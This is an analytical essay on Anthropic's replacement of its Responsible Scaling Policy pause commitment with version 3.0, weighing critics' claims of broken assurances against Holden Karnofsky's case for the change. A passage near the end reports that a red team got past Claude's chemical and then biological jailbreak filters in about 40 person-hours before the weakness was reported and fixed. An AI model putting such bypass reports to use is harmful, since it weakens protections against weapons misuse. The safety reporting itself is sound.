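In Thomas's account, no version of the policy explained exactly what a "commitment" was, and the early ones had ambiguities "you could drive a truck through". He did not describe a deliberate deception. Anthropic had no secret internal version that settled the ambiguities, so employees had to go by the authors' intentions, past decisions and a general sense of what would be reasonable. A sincere employee could easily tell a friend that the company would pause without having asked what would happen if the board changed its mind. While the pause commitment was still in force, one critic wrote that many employees probably hadn't thought about it and expected Anthropic to be more cautious than was plausible.

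Habryka is less forgiving about senior staff. He argues that they helped draft the policy and very likely took part in the decision to change it, so it is unclear who could have deceived them. He also thinks they benefited, since the RSP made it socially acceptable to work at a company that was racing to build powerful AI. This is a good reason to hold them responsible for what they said, but weaker evidence that they knew it was false, because people often sincerely believe what benefits them.

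Karnofsky concedes that it had been easy to see the RSP as a commitment to pause unilaterally and writes that "Anthropic is responsible for that". But when a commenter said that people had made career decisions because of the promise, he answered that he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who promised what. He guessed that such claims were at least partly true. He could not recall encountering such promises firsthand, but he had been at the company for only about a year.

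The public evidence still contains few specifics. It consists largely of one written exchange whose meaning the participants dispute, several people's recollections of what unnamed employees said, and Thomas's general admission. Together, these make it very likely that employees often presented the pause commitment as firm. I have found no quotation in which a named employee promised that Anthropic would never remove it.

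### The earlier assurance about the frontier

Before the RSP existed, many outsiders worried less about Anthropic because they believed it would not push the frontier, meaning build AI more capable than what its competitors already had. Ruben Bloom, who has worked with Habryka on LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that "Anthropic commits to not push the frontier". They were explaining why they were willing to work for a company in the AI race.

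Mowshowitz says he had the same impression. He remembers many people conveying it, "with various wordings and degrees of commitment attached", and acknowledges that the message may have changed as it passed from person to person. One commenter on Karnofsky's essay claimed that Dario Amodei had told early investors the same thing, but named no investor and gave no source, so the claim is weak evidence.

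Mowshowitz summarizes Anthropic's later answer as "oh we never promised not to do that", but doesn't attribute the words to anyone. Habryka reports that many employees denied that Anthropic had broken such a promise. In 2023, Anthropic stated publicly that working with frontier models was essential for developing ways to make AI safer. A company could hold that position whether it stayed close behind the leaders or tried to overtake them. By April 2026, Mowshowitz considered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to be very clearly at the frontier.

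This assurance is much harder to establish than the pause commitment. Habryka himself says that the evidence for it is largely private and looks ambiguous to outsiders. Robert Long, a philosopher who works on AI, suggested that Anthropic's official position never strictly implied the assurance, but that the company gave a strong impression of it and benefited from that. Thomas, an Anthropic employee, partly supports this. He thinks the company's "non-frontier-pushing rhetoric" mattered significantly more than the RSP in recruiting people worried about safety. Nobody has produced a document in which Anthropic made the promise.

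Bloom says Anthropic's employees first reassured him that the company would not push the frontier. After Anthropic abandoned that restraint, he says, "the story for Anthropic's safety was the RSP", and then Anthropic gave up the RSP's central commitment too. Mowshowitz also connects the two reversals. He says Anthropic must have known that people were making major decisions because of the first assurance, yet he saw no sign that anyone corrected them.

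Two reversals are a small sample, and someone who doubts the first promise will count only one. But Habryka's account strengthens the connection between them. If employees answered complaints about the vague assurance by pointing to the RSP as the explicit one, they were asking people to trust the policy because it was firmer. Removing that explicit assurance also removes their answer to the earlier complaints. Bloom and Habryka are colleagues, so their accounts may not be fully independent.

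Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, said he had never given the RSP the "faintest, tiniest credence". In the LessWrong discussion of Mowshowitz's essay, one commenter looked for a written prediction by Yudkowsky that the RSP was empty and found none. Another said they remembered him making predictions of this kind at an event in 2024, to Anthropic staff and a room of thirty or more people.

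### When insiders knew

Anthropic discussed a policy like version 3.0 for more than a year before telling the public. Karnofsky started advising the company on the RSP about a year after the company adopted it, and joined full-time in January 2025 with the RSP as his main focus. Thomas knows of early discussion from that same month that many staff could read.

| Date | Inside Anthropic | In public |
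|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Staff can read early discussion of something like version 3.0 | Version 2.0, with the pause commitment, is in force |
| February 2025 | Karnofsky starts pushing for the change | No announcement |
| March to May 2025 | Karnofsky continues to push for it | Anthropic publishes versions 2.1 and 2.2, which keep the pause commitment |
| 22 May 2025 | The new approach has been under discussion for at least four months | A spokesperson defends the policy's stability to Obsolete |
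| Late 2025 | More staff can see drafts close to the final text | The pause commitment remains in force |
| February 2026 | The board has approved the change only "very recently", according to Mowshowitz | Anthropic publishes version 3.0 on the 24th |

In May 2025, an Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the company could not simply update the policy "at any time", and called it "rigorous in how we refine and update our commitments". By then, Karnofsky had been pushing for about three months to remove the policy's most important commitment.

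The statement accurately described the procedure. Karnofsky made nearly the same argument in 2026, when he called the revision "a very long and effortful process" and rejected the idea that Anthropic could revise its commitments at any time. He also wanted future revisions to be somewhat easier. But Obsolete was asking how far people could rely on the commitments, and a slow procedure only partly answers that question. Readers would have found it far more useful to know that Anthropic was considering a policy without the pause commitment.

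There are innocent explanations. The spokesperson may not have known about the discussion. Companies also rarely announce proposals that their boards have not approved, and in May 2025 this one could still have failed. Thomas also rejects the assumption behind Ó hÉigeartaigh's question. He doesn't think Anthropic decided at a single moment that the commitments were no longer firm. The late board vote partly supports him, since the pause commitment was formally Anthropic's policy until the board replaced it.

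These explanations are less convincing for late 2025. Thomas says drafts "pretty similar" to the final policy had been widely visible to staff for at least three months. Anthropic could have told the public that it was reconsidering the pause commitment without saying what would replace it. An announcement would have had drawbacks, including criticism of a plan that might still change, but it would also have let outsiders object before the board voted.

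Employees who called the pause commitment ironclad were probably not hiding a plan to drop it, because there is no evidence that such a plan existed yet. Thomas places their statements in 2023 and 2024, and the earliest discussion he mentions of changing the commitment was in January 2025. The stronger complaint is that in 2025 Anthropic left those assurances uncorrected while its own staff could read about what would replace the commitment. Someone who joined that autumn because of the commitment could have discovered soon after arriving that colleagues were already working on a policy without it.

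## Who relied on the commitments, and for what decisions

In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commenter aysja made the most direct claim that people relied on the commitments. Aysja wrote that the pause commitment was "something many people were relying on, making career decisions on the basis of". Karnofsky complained in reply that specifics were missing, including who had made important plans because of the promise and who was harmed.

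That is a fair challenge. To show that the pause commitment misled someone into a choice that left them worse off, a critic would need to identify the person and the decision, and give some reason to think the person would otherwise have decided differently. No named employee, former employee, donor or investor in that discussion or in the exchanges Mowshowitz collected says they made a decision about a job, a grant or an investment because of the pause commitment.

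The lack of firsthand accounts in two online discussions doesn't show that nobody relied on the commitment, because the people with the most to say have reasons to keep quiet. An employee who joined because of the commitment and stayed would be criticizing a current employer. Someone who left a good job elsewhere would have to publicly admit a mistake in judgment. Without their accounts, though, claims about "many people" come from inference and secondhand reports.

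Ó hÉigeartaigh's version of the accusation is easier to test because he listed four purposes for which Anthropic and its staff had allegedly used the firmer-sounding commitments. Thomas responded to all four.

| Alleged use | Who might have relied on the commitments | Thomas's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissing and undermining critics | Critics who held back, and people who discounted their warnings | He expects that this happened, but thinks the Hubinger exchange is a bad example |
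| Recruiting people worried about safety | People who joined Anthropic | The policy "definitely played some role", but talk of not pushing the frontier mattered more |
| Arguing for voluntary if-then commitments when governments were more open to stricter rules | Advocates and lawmakers | The aim was to get such commitments into law |
| Raising money from safety-conscious investors | Investors | He declined to comment on internal fundraising |

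Ó hÉigeartaigh called the fourth use plausible and said he could not yet confirm it.

### People who joined Anthropic

Thomas's answer on recruitment is the best evidence that anyone relied on the policy. His answer makes it likely that the policy influenced some people's decisions to join, but he did not name them or say how many there were. He also said he regretted whatever part he had played.

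Some Anthropic staff joined before the policy was published in September 2023, so they can't have relied on it when deciding to join. While arguing a related point, Beth Barnes, who founded METR, listed from memory thirty people at Anthropic with earlier experience in technical safety work, and expected to be wrong about roughly two of them. Her list includes Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah, who helped found the company in 2021. Only later recruits could have joined because of the policy, and those who joined from October 2024 could have read the escape clause first.

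How much a recruit relied on the pause commitment also depends on what else they were considering. A comment under *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, the LessWrong post that announced the policy in 2023, compares Anthropic with its rivals while the commitment was still in force. At that time xAI, Meta and DeepSeek had no public safety policies, and the commenter thought that they, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had clearly worse governance than Anthropic. A researcher who had already decided to work for an AI company might well have picked Anthropic even with a much weaker policy. The pause commitment would have mattered far more to someone unsure whether to work for any such company, and those are the people most likely to have a serious complaint.

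The same commenter called Anthropic's presentation of the policy "at least misleading to the AI safety community". People had taken it to mean that Anthropic would pause until its safeguards were good enough, but the commenter didn't expect Anthropic to do so. The comment predates version 3.0, so it can't have been influenced by hindsight. It is good evidence that some outsiders held the mistaken belief, but it doesn't show that the belief affected anyone's choice of job.

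### Evaluation research and the 60% estimate

Habryka makes the largest claim about reliance, which covers the whole field of AI safety. In his account, about three years before version 3.0, people worried about AI faced a choice between asking governments to slow AI development directly and asking companies and governments for if-then commitments. The second plan needed tests to show when an "if" had come true, so some people went to METR and Apollo Research, which both test AI models for dangerous behavior. Others went to companies and governments to work on the "thens".

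Habryka calls this the decision that most affected where talent went in AI safety. He guesses that around 60% of the field's talent and funding moved to plans of this kind. He relies mostly on his memory of talking with people who were considering joining METR or Apollo, and of assessing both organizations for grants. He says the case for RSPs seemed central in those conversations, though he is not overwhelmingly confident about the timing.

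In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025) describes how METR's policy team, which he directs, works on the thresholds that should trigger stronger security. He presents companies' policies as conditional red lines. METR proposed this approach before Anthropic adopted it, so Anthropic's pledge cannot be the reason METR took it up.

Several people in the LessWrong discussion thought Habryka's estimate was too high. One pointed to work on understanding and reducing misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend, and gave Redwood Research as an example. This commenter also thought METR and Apollo had moved away from the if-then strategy at least a year earlier. Painter's talk appeared in February 2025, so METR was probably still doing a fair amount of work on that strategy until about then.

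Karnofsky objected that interest in evaluations came before the idea of if-then commitments, and that evaluations attracted more resources at nearly every point. He added that evaluations have other uses and that most people in AI safety work on neither evaluations nor if-then commitments. Habryka accepted that METR's interest in evaluations came first, but said that evaluations became the popular thing to work on at about the time that RSPs did, because the arguments for the two were closely linked.

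Barnes said METR's purpose, to keep an AI catastrophe from taking the world by surprise, had stayed broadly the same. She said her memory is not great, so she might once have emphasized conditional commitments more. She also denied that METR had taken many people away from other safety work. By her count, only two or three of its staff had worked full-time in technical AI safety just before joining.

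Another commenter then listed fourteen people at METR, including Barnes, who had been around AI safety for years. Barnes answered that many of them had never held a full-time technical safety job. She said some had come from grantmaking or operations, and one straight from an undergraduate degree, but conceded that she had first overstated the point. The disagreement was largely about whom to count. Habryka replied that he had never meant to count only technical researchers, because he thinks people with general, entrepreneurial or communication skills are more valuable at the margin.

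Habryka also cited Anthropic to defend his claim about the field. He believed that almost half of all safety talent worked there and that most of the company's safety work in 2024 and 2025 was oriented around the RSP. Karnofsky said this didn't sound "remotely right". He wrote that the RSP had given a lot of safety work an organizing framework, but that the work would have made sense without it. Habryka then agreed that he had overstated the ratios and estimated that the RSP was responsible for 15% to 20% of the work at Anthropic.

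That correction is hard to reconcile with the 60%. If half the field works at Anthropic and the RSP accounts for at most a fifth of their work, Anthropic contributes at most about 10 percentage points. To reach 60%, every safety researcher outside Anthropic would have to be working on if-then plans, but Habryka says that other people kept doing different things. His estimate could still be right, because it also covered funding and he may have meant to leave out the companies' own staff. But as a figure for the whole field's talent, 60% is almost certainly too high.

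Karnofsky gives one clear case of the policy directing people's work. Anthropic's researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, the screening programs behind the ASL-3 safeguards, largely because the RSP put pressure on the company to make its models resist jailbreaks. He concedes that this was not obviously better than what they would otherwise have done. But Anthropic used what they built, so version 3.0 did not waste their effort.

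Researchers who chose to work on evaluations are worse off. They were counting on companies and governments to act on the results of their tests, and Anthropic, which adopted the idea first, has now withdrawn its promise to stop. But they depended on governments at least as much as on Anthropic, and their tests are still useful because, as Habryka acknowledges, they can also inform policymakers and the public. Some of these researchers probably did rely on companies keeping such commitments, but their loss is partial and Anthropic caused only some of it.

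### Plans that assumed secure models

In Habryka's most detailed example of reliance, he often heard people say that the United States had to beat China to powerful AI. He would answer that China would simply steal the model weights. They would reply that Anthropic had committed to preventing such theft, and that OpenAI would probably manage to prevent it too if that was achievable. He thinks some of them would have changed their strategy substantially if they had understood how drastic the necessary security measures were. He is referring to safety researchers and leaders in effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on AI risk.

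Habryka's account gives a specific way that a commitment could mislead people who had never considered working for Anthropic. It is unverified, though, because he does not say who these people were or what they did as a result. Another commenter had discussed the strictest level of security with funders and policy researchers about a year earlier and never heard anyone mention Anthropic's RSP. In that commenter's experience, people were responding to RAND's report on protecting model weights and to *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the race to build advanced AI. Habryka said he meant people outside computer security, which may explain part of the difference.

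### Advocates of conditional rules

Ó hÉigeartaigh's third charge is that Anthropic used its commitments to argue for voluntary rules when governments might have accepted stricter ones. According to Thomas, Anthropic intended nearly the opposite and had hoped that a successful voluntary trial would lead to laws.

Thomas concedes that this failed. Political will changed, other companies adopted little of substance, and sensible, precise thresholds proved extremely hard to write years in advance. He calls the last problem "kind of a success story" because a voluntary trial exposed a bad rule before any legislature made it compulsory. He asked Ó hÉigeartaigh how overstating the strength of the commitments could have made regulation less likely.

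In 2023, a critic argued under Anthropic's announcement that self-regulation tends either to prevent laws or to serve as their template, so a weak policy would "actively harm the efforts to push for ambitious slowdowns". The critic thought advocates could have asked for much more, because the American public already favored slowing down and more policymakers were becoming worried. If this is right, overstating the commitments did damage by making a weak template look strong.

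Habryka similarly says that in 2024 and 2025, people in AI policy concentrated on evaluations and company policies when they should have been telling policymakers directly about the risk of extinction. He would have preferred work on measures such as making developers liable for harm their AI causes, as the California bill SB 1047 had proposed.

Karnofsky doubts that advocates gave up much by choosing conditional rules. He has seen almost no appetite for rules that would slow AI down immediately, and he thinks weak political will hurts people who want a pause now even more than it hurts supporters of RSPs. He also thinks a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at the point where the original RSP implied it. Habryka answers that he never proposed a sudden pause in 2023 and that measures to slow AI gradually have made some progress. Nobody can know what more lobbying for direct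 regulation would have achieved, so it remains uncertain how much advocates gave up.

At least one group did make that choice. A campaigner in the same discussion wrote that "We campaigned a bit for a conditional treaty", and that the group would happily have supported an unconditional one but found no appetite for either. The campaigner does not mention Anthropic's policy as a reason. Another commenter told Habryka that his view of RSPs had "aged better than mine" and planned to write about why. This commenter admits to having trusted the approach too much, but does not say what decisions that trust led to.

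The strongest evidence of reliance is the legislation that Williams and Freund trace to company frameworks. Lawmakers built on the practice of having such a policy but did not require a pause, and Karnofsky says no regulation requiring one has come close to passing.

Even so, what these laws can require of a company depends partly on what it promises in its own policy. A commenter pointed out that the California and New York laws require developers to have a safety framework and to follow it. By removing the pause commitment, Anthropic probably weakened the legal obligations that would otherwise have applied to it.

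### Critics who held back

Mowshowitz explains why some critics might have gone easier on Anthropic. He says many people who feared extinction from AI saw RSPs as a compromise in which a company could go ahead for now because it would have to stop if it couldn't meet its conditions. Anyone who accepted that bargain had less reason to oppose Anthropic in the meantime. When Anthropic removed the requirement to stop, it kept whatever goodwill it had already gained from the bargain.

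Critics who commented publicly mostly didn't trust the commitments. In an earlier essay, *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, Mowshowitz wrote that no company had shown anything close to a responsible policy on which models it was willing to train, though he thought Anthropic was nearer to one on deployment. When a commenter greeted the 2023 policy with "Yay Anthropic", another suggested deleting the "Yay". In 2025, a reader replying to Greenblatt in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* had been assuming that these policies were public relations and that a company would quickly revise one that got in the way of a release.

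These people can hardly say they relied on the pause commitment, but Ó hÉigeartaigh's charge about critics doesn't require that they did. If an Anthropic employee told an audience that a skeptic had misread the policy, and the audience believed the employee, then the audience relied on the commitment and the skeptic lost influence without having trusted Anthropic.

Critics who held back are nearly impossible to count, because a decision not to write a hostile essay leaves no record. Their silence may also have had little to do with the pause commitment. Zach Stein-Perlman, who followed AI companies' safety policies closely, wrote in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* (2024) that people paid almost no attention to what the policies said. He thought the usual view was just that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had safety plans and other companies didn't. People who knew so little about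 the policy would probably have given Anthropic similar credit for a weaker one, and they were unlikely to check an employee's description of it against the text.

One anonymous reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter describes having trusted the commitment. After version 3.0, this person wrote of being "clearly incompetent at trustworthiness evaluation" and of no longer taking anything Anthropic publishes at face value. The reader did not mention any decision based on that trust.

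### Investors and donors

The evidence about investors is the weakest. When Thomas declined to discuss fundraising, he checked that Ó hÉigeartaigh wasn't thinking of the Series A, Anthropic's first major funding round, which took place well before the RSP existed. Investors in that round may have heard the alleged assurance about not pushing the frontier, but they can't have relied on the RSP. Thomas's refusal to comment is weak evidence either way, because employees can seldom discuss fundraising.

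Later investors could have relied on the RSP, but most had little reason to want a pause. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic assured businesses that the policy "will not alter current uses of Claude or disrupt availability of our products", and compared it to the pre-market safety testing of cars and aircraft. An investor who cared mainly about returns would have found this reassuring and seen an actual pause as a risk. Some people who invested after September 2023 partly for safety reasons may have relied on the commitment, but none is named in the public exchanges.

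Donors who cared about AI risk had more reason to rely on the if-then approach as a whole, because they were paying for the tests it needed. Habryka's memory of assessing METR and Apollo for grants is the closest thing to direct evidence, but he does not identify a grant that would have gone elsewhere if funders had expected Anthropic to drop the pause commitment.

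## Anthropic's case for the change, and the objections to it

Anthropic argues that keeping the pause commitment would have made AI more dangerous. If so, people who relied on the commitment might still accept its removal. Karnofsky gives the fullest version of the argument in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he takes "significant responsibility" for the change and says he is speaking only for himself.

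Holden Karnofsky is well informed but far from neutral. His job is to design the RSP, according to *Holden Karnofsky*, a profile on the website of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, and he previously ran Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of work on AI risk. Soon after Anthropic hired him, Fortune (2025) reported that he was married to the company's president. He has disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, so a long pause could have cost his household a lot of money. His reports of what happened inside Anthropic call for more caution than his reasoning, which anyone can check.

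Karnofsky wants the largest reduction in risk for each unit of "business pain", and doesn't think the strictest policy is automatically the safest. If a rule is very burdensome and achieves little, he expects staff to follow its letter and ignore its purpose, and other people to turn against safety rules in general. Much of the extra work also falls on the employees who care most about safety. He might think differently if governments were willing to treat AI like nuclear power.

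He also says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of RSPs, and that they could achieve their other goals without ironclad commitments.

### Pausing alone

Anthropic's central argument is that other companies would keep going if it stopped. In version 3.0, Anthropic writes that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In remarks quoted in Mowshowitz's "A Matter of Trust", Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

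Karnofsky adds that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides would gain by cooperating but each is tempted to betray the other. He believes some companies close behind the leaders would see any pause as an opportunity, though he declines to name them. He expects that, in the current political climate, pausing alone would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals raise money and recruit. It could also make a wider agreement harder to reach, because a company is in a better position to propose that everyone stop when it is ahead.

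This argument holds only if Anthropic remains the careful company. A commenter under Karnofsky's essay objected that caution is not permanent. If a company drops its restraints to keep up with a reckless rival, it has become less cautious, and the world gains less from having it near the front of AI development. Karnofsky answers that Anthropic can reduce risk in ways that don't involve slowing down, possibly by more than a slowdown would. That may be true, but the argument then depends on what Anthropic does with its position.

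Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic can now pass a dangerous threshold before any rival does, even if its contribution to the risk is large. The old escape clause applied only if a rival had already passed the threshold or was about to. Kaplan defended continuing in a scenario where Anthropic was "not actually contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem", but a company that builds the most dangerous model adds risk until others catch up. Anthropic would still have to delay if it had a clear lead, but a lead of a few months might not count. The argument against pausing alone is therefore strong when Anthropic is level with or behind less careful rivals, but much weaker when it is slightly ahead. By April 2026, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was arguably in the lead.

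### The precommitment objection

Another commenter argued that even if Karnofsky is right that a lone pause in the middle of a race would do more harm than good, that is no reason to drop the pledge. According to the commenter, everyone had known from the start that a pause would look like a bad idea at that point. A precommitment is a decision that someone makes in advance and keeps even when it hurts. If other people believe it, they may act differently, and the situation in which it hurts may never arise.

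The commenter compared this to nuclear deterrence. A country threatens to retaliate if an enemy attacks it with nuclear weapons. Once the attack has happened, retaliation would kill millions of people and save nobody, so a leader who considered only the consequences from then on would not retaliate. But the threat deters the enemy only if the enemy expects the leader to retaliate anyway. In this comparison, version 3.0 is like deciding after the first strike that there is no point in retaliating.

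The commenter claimed that Anthropic's pledge was never credible, so its failure is weak evidence about what a credible pledge would have done. The commenter wasn't sure that a credible pledge would have prevented the race.

The comparison doesn't fit Anthropic's rivals well. Retaliation hurts the attacker, but a pause mainly hurts the company that pauses. If competitors would welcome Anthropic's absence, its promise to stop gives them no reason to slow down. A promise to match other companies' restraint would influence them more, and Anthropic made a limited version of that promise in Appendix A.

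But the pledge, though aimed partly at rivals, could also restrain Anthropic's future leaders and show governments that the company believed its own warnings. The objection succeeds for these two purposes, because a pledge does neither if leaders can drop it when keeping it hurts the company.

Karnofsky replies that nobody knows enough to write a good commitment of this kind. He thinks Anthropic should pause alone under some future circumstances, which he has described in a private document. But he has "very low confidence" that he could turn them into firm conditions, because so much depends on the political environment and on which evidence people would find convincing. This is a serious answer, since a company can do harm by keeping a bad promise, but it is also a reason not to have made the promise in 2023, when Anthropic knew even less.

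### The grey zone

The original plan assumed that Anthropic could tell when a model became dangerous and then show governments its evidence. Karnofsky now expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but can't make a convincing case that it is high.

Biological weapons are the main example. Anthropic says its models pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly and easily. It therefore can't rule out that a model would help someone make a weapon, but a good test score doesn't show that a beginner could succeed in a laboratory. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. More than nine months after Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence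 that the risk was high.

Under the pause commitment, a company would have to stop when it could no longer show that its model was safe enough, perhaps years before it could persuade anyone else that the model was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks most people would see a pause at that point as "crying wolf".

Aysja drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if nobody can measure the risk, no AI company knows whether what it is doing is safe. Anthropic had found red lines hard to define, and in aysja's view it responded by getting rid of them. Karnofsky rejected the assumption that a stricter commitment is always less reckless, and said the technical picture looked at least somewhat better than two years earlier.

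Aysja's argument is stronger. The grey zone explains why Anthropic might fail to convince a government, but it doesn't show that releasing the model is acceptable. Karnofsky himself favors regulation modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration, under which developers would have to make the case that their risks are low. A company in the grey zone couldn't do that. So the case for releasing the model still depends on what competitors would do.

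The grey zone also makes gradual change harder to notice. In a press interview quoted by Mowshowitz, METR's policy director, Painter, worried that without fixed thresholds there could be a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. He also liked the new emphasis on public risk reports. Karnofsky agrees that there may be no single line to cross, so he doubts that fixed thresholds would have worked.

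### Security against the strongest states

Karnofsky's view is that Anthropic could not protect its weights from state-backed attackers without a long slowdown. This matters because the deadline was close. In February 2026, the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability that its models would reach the relevant capability thresholds within two years. Habryka agrees that the goal was unachievable, which is useful evidence because he has no wish to help Anthropic's defense.

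Anthropic supports the claim with a RAND report that describes SL5, RAND's highest security standard, as "currently not possible". But the next standard Anthropic would have had to meet was the old ASL-4 security standard, which Williams and Freund match to SL4, one level below SL5. The report's statement shows how hard the problem eventually becomes, but the evidence that ASL-4 was out of reach is mostly Karnofsky's and Habryka's judgment.

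The obstacle is also partly commercial. In the discussion of Karnofsky's essay, one commenter pointed out that the US government already used Claude to process classified information, so some version of it must run on very secure machines. Others answered that Anthropic also keeps the weights in many data centers connected to the internet, and would have to shut down its consumer product to change that. Confining the weights to secure servers would also halt training of its best models for months or years. Anthropic could probably become much more secure if it were willing to accept both losses, and the pause commitment had implied that it might have to.

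Anthropic had never fully defined ASL-4 and ASL-5, so it could have written standards that were easy to meet and claimed to have kept its word. It says it rejected this option because it "would undermine the intended spirit of the RSP". Doing so would have been less honest and would have made a broken promise much harder for critics to prove, so Anthropic deserves some credit for changing the rule openly.

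### Pressure to judge models harmless

Karnofsky argues that Anthropic's staff can describe risks more honestly if a bad finding no longer triggers a pause. Under the earlier policy, staff knew that declaring a model to be over one of the next thresholds would require a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company, with little apparent benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

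Aysja replied that this pressure should "seriously call Anthropic's ability to self-govern into question". Without the pause commitment, the company has less reason to pretend that a dangerous model is safe, but it is also free to release the model. Aysja expected the conflict between safety and commercial success to grow as AI becomes more powerful.

Karnofsky answered that he had meant psychological pressure, such as people's reluctance to admit a mistake, and not pressure from executives. He didn't see it as a failure of governance. But the distinction matters less than he suggests, because outsiders have reason to doubt even a sincere assessment if the people making it know that one answer could cripple their employer.

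Anthropic could also have dealt with the pressure by keeping the consequence and letting an outside reviewer with no stake in the company decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Version 3.0 requires outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has significantly redacted it. Even then, the reviewers only comment and don't decide anything.

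Karnofsky says suitable reviewers are hard to find because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety and could become major donors to the nonprofits best qualified to do the reviews. He also worries that an unreasonable reviewer could do damage, and that Anthropic would struggle to respond because the evidence would be confidential. Anthropic is running reviews voluntarily to gain experience. These real difficulties are reasons to introduce independent judgment gradually, but they don't show that removing the pause was the better solution.

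The new policy doesn't remove the pressure either. Anthropic still has a commercial reason to conclude that a model isn't highly capable, because the opposite conclusion can bring outside review and, in some scenarios, a duty to delay. It also has a reason to find that its marginal risk is small. But the consequences of an unwelcome finding are milder than before, so the pressure is probably weaker.

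### Goals that staff can meet

Karnofsky believes that people get more done with ambitious but achievable goals than with impossible ones. His best example is Anthropic's effort to make its models resist jailbreaks. Engineers had to build classifiers into the company's products and keep them cheap to run, while other staff handled complaints from customers and worked with outside platforms that offered Claude. Many of these people had other priorities. Karnofsky thinks they cooperated because the goal was public in the RSP and the company's leaders supported it.

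The goals for ASL-4, by contrast, felt "daunting and abstract", and staff could either try projects that were unlikely to succeed or make small improvements and hope the deadline was far away. ASL-3 security fell somewhere in between. Employees disagreed about whether they had to stop sophisticated colleagues from stealing the model weights. The company put a lot of effort into limiting how quickly data could leave its systems, and Karnofsky worries that it neglected routine security. He compares the choice of goals to running five kilometers, which he does faster when trying to beat his personal record than when trying to set a world record.

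Habryka questioned how much the jailbreak work had achieved. He guessed that a determined person could get past any model's restrictions in about ten hours, and cited a published attack on Claude. Thomas pointed out that the attack concerned a chemical weapon, which the ASL-3 protections did not cover at the time. A member of the team behind the attack agreed, but added that the team had later bypassed the biological filters too, in about 40 person-hours. The team reported the weakness, and it has since been fixed. The safeguards therefore seem to slow attackers down but remain far from unbreakable.

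Even if the jailbreak work succeeded, it doesn't show that goals work as well without the threat of a blocked release, because Anthropic did the work while the old policy could still block one. Karnofsky thinks the public goal mattered more than the threat, but this one case can't show which mattered more. He concedes that embarrassment and poor performance reviews are a weaker incentive than having to stop training. Mowshowitz fears that Anthropic will invest too little in difficult precautions now that it can proceed without them.

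### Why Anthropic did not wait

Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment until a reckless competitor forced it to use the escape clause. Karnofsky says this wouldn't "obviously" have been the wrong decision, but gives several reasons against it.

His practical objection is that Anthropic would have had two incompatible plans. Under the Roadmap, staff work on the most useful goals they can achieve, while the old policy required them to aim for whatever would make the risks low. Managers would have had to tell everyone to follow the Roadmap and disregard the official requirements. He also thinks the old policy was already distorting the company's work every day, and that it might soon be too late to change it.

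He also disagrees with people who expected the escape clause to produce a useful public alarm. He thinks that in the grey zone, Anthropic would have invoked the clause, nobody would have reacted, and other companies would have learned that they could drop a safety commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He thinks revising the policy early and explaining the reasons sets a better example. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic broke its promises, agrees that announcing the change early was better than waiting until Anthropic needed to violate the old policy.

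Changing the policy early let Anthropic avoid the public admission of danger that the escape clause required, a drawback that Karnofsky discusses only briefly. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to acknowledge in its Risk Reports when its models pose significant risks. But Williams and Freund doubt that admitting in a report that the risk is unacceptably high, while defending a release, would provoke the same reaction as breaking a commitment to pause.

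### The missing political will

Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, attributes the change mainly to politics. He endorsed a post, also quoted by Mowshowitz, which argued that voluntary commitments to slow down made sense in 2024, when they might have led to an international agreement, but no longer made sense. "We misjudged what the environment would look like at this point", Bowman wrote. He thinks the new commitments still have "some heft" because outsiders can verify more of what Anthropic does.

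Karnofsky puts less weight on the lack of interest in regulation, which he finds disappointing but calls old news. He says the revision was mainly about correcting flaws in the policy's design. He acknowledges that people at Anthropic give different accounts of what changed, and attributes this to their different understandings of the original policy. That is believable, but it also means there was no single agreed reason for dropping the commitment.

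Critics accuse Anthropic of citing a lack of political will after doing little to build it. I.M.J. McInnis wrote that political will is partly the responsibility of the leading AI companies. McInnis wanted Dario Amodei to say publicly that a pause was "possible and desirable", and accused him of using earlier essays to make the idea look unreasonable. McInnis thought that if competition was forcing Anthropic to give up measures that were good for human survival, the company should have been "screaming from the rooftops". Another critic, Aysja, complained that Anthropic hadn't publicly offered to pause if everyone else did.

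Defenders in the same discussion answered that Anthropic had supported regulation, funded political groups that favor it, and opposed attempts to stop US states from passing their own AI laws. A critic welcomed Anthropic's stance on state laws but argued that its other efforts would never force it to make a sacrifice. The critic also noted that Anthropic had justified its political spending partly by the need to keep America ahead in the AI race, a justification that fits poorly with building support for slowing down.

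The charge seems partly fair. Anthropic did more for regulation than its harshest critics acknowledge, and nobody can show that a louder campaign would have changed US policy. But a company that says it can't be safe alone has an unusually strong reason to ask for rules that would bind it. Williams and Freund, who largely accept Anthropic's reasoning, also think its lobbying falls short of what that reasoning requires. Karnofsky did write that "We can't leave this up to the companies", but deep in a long essay for specialists.

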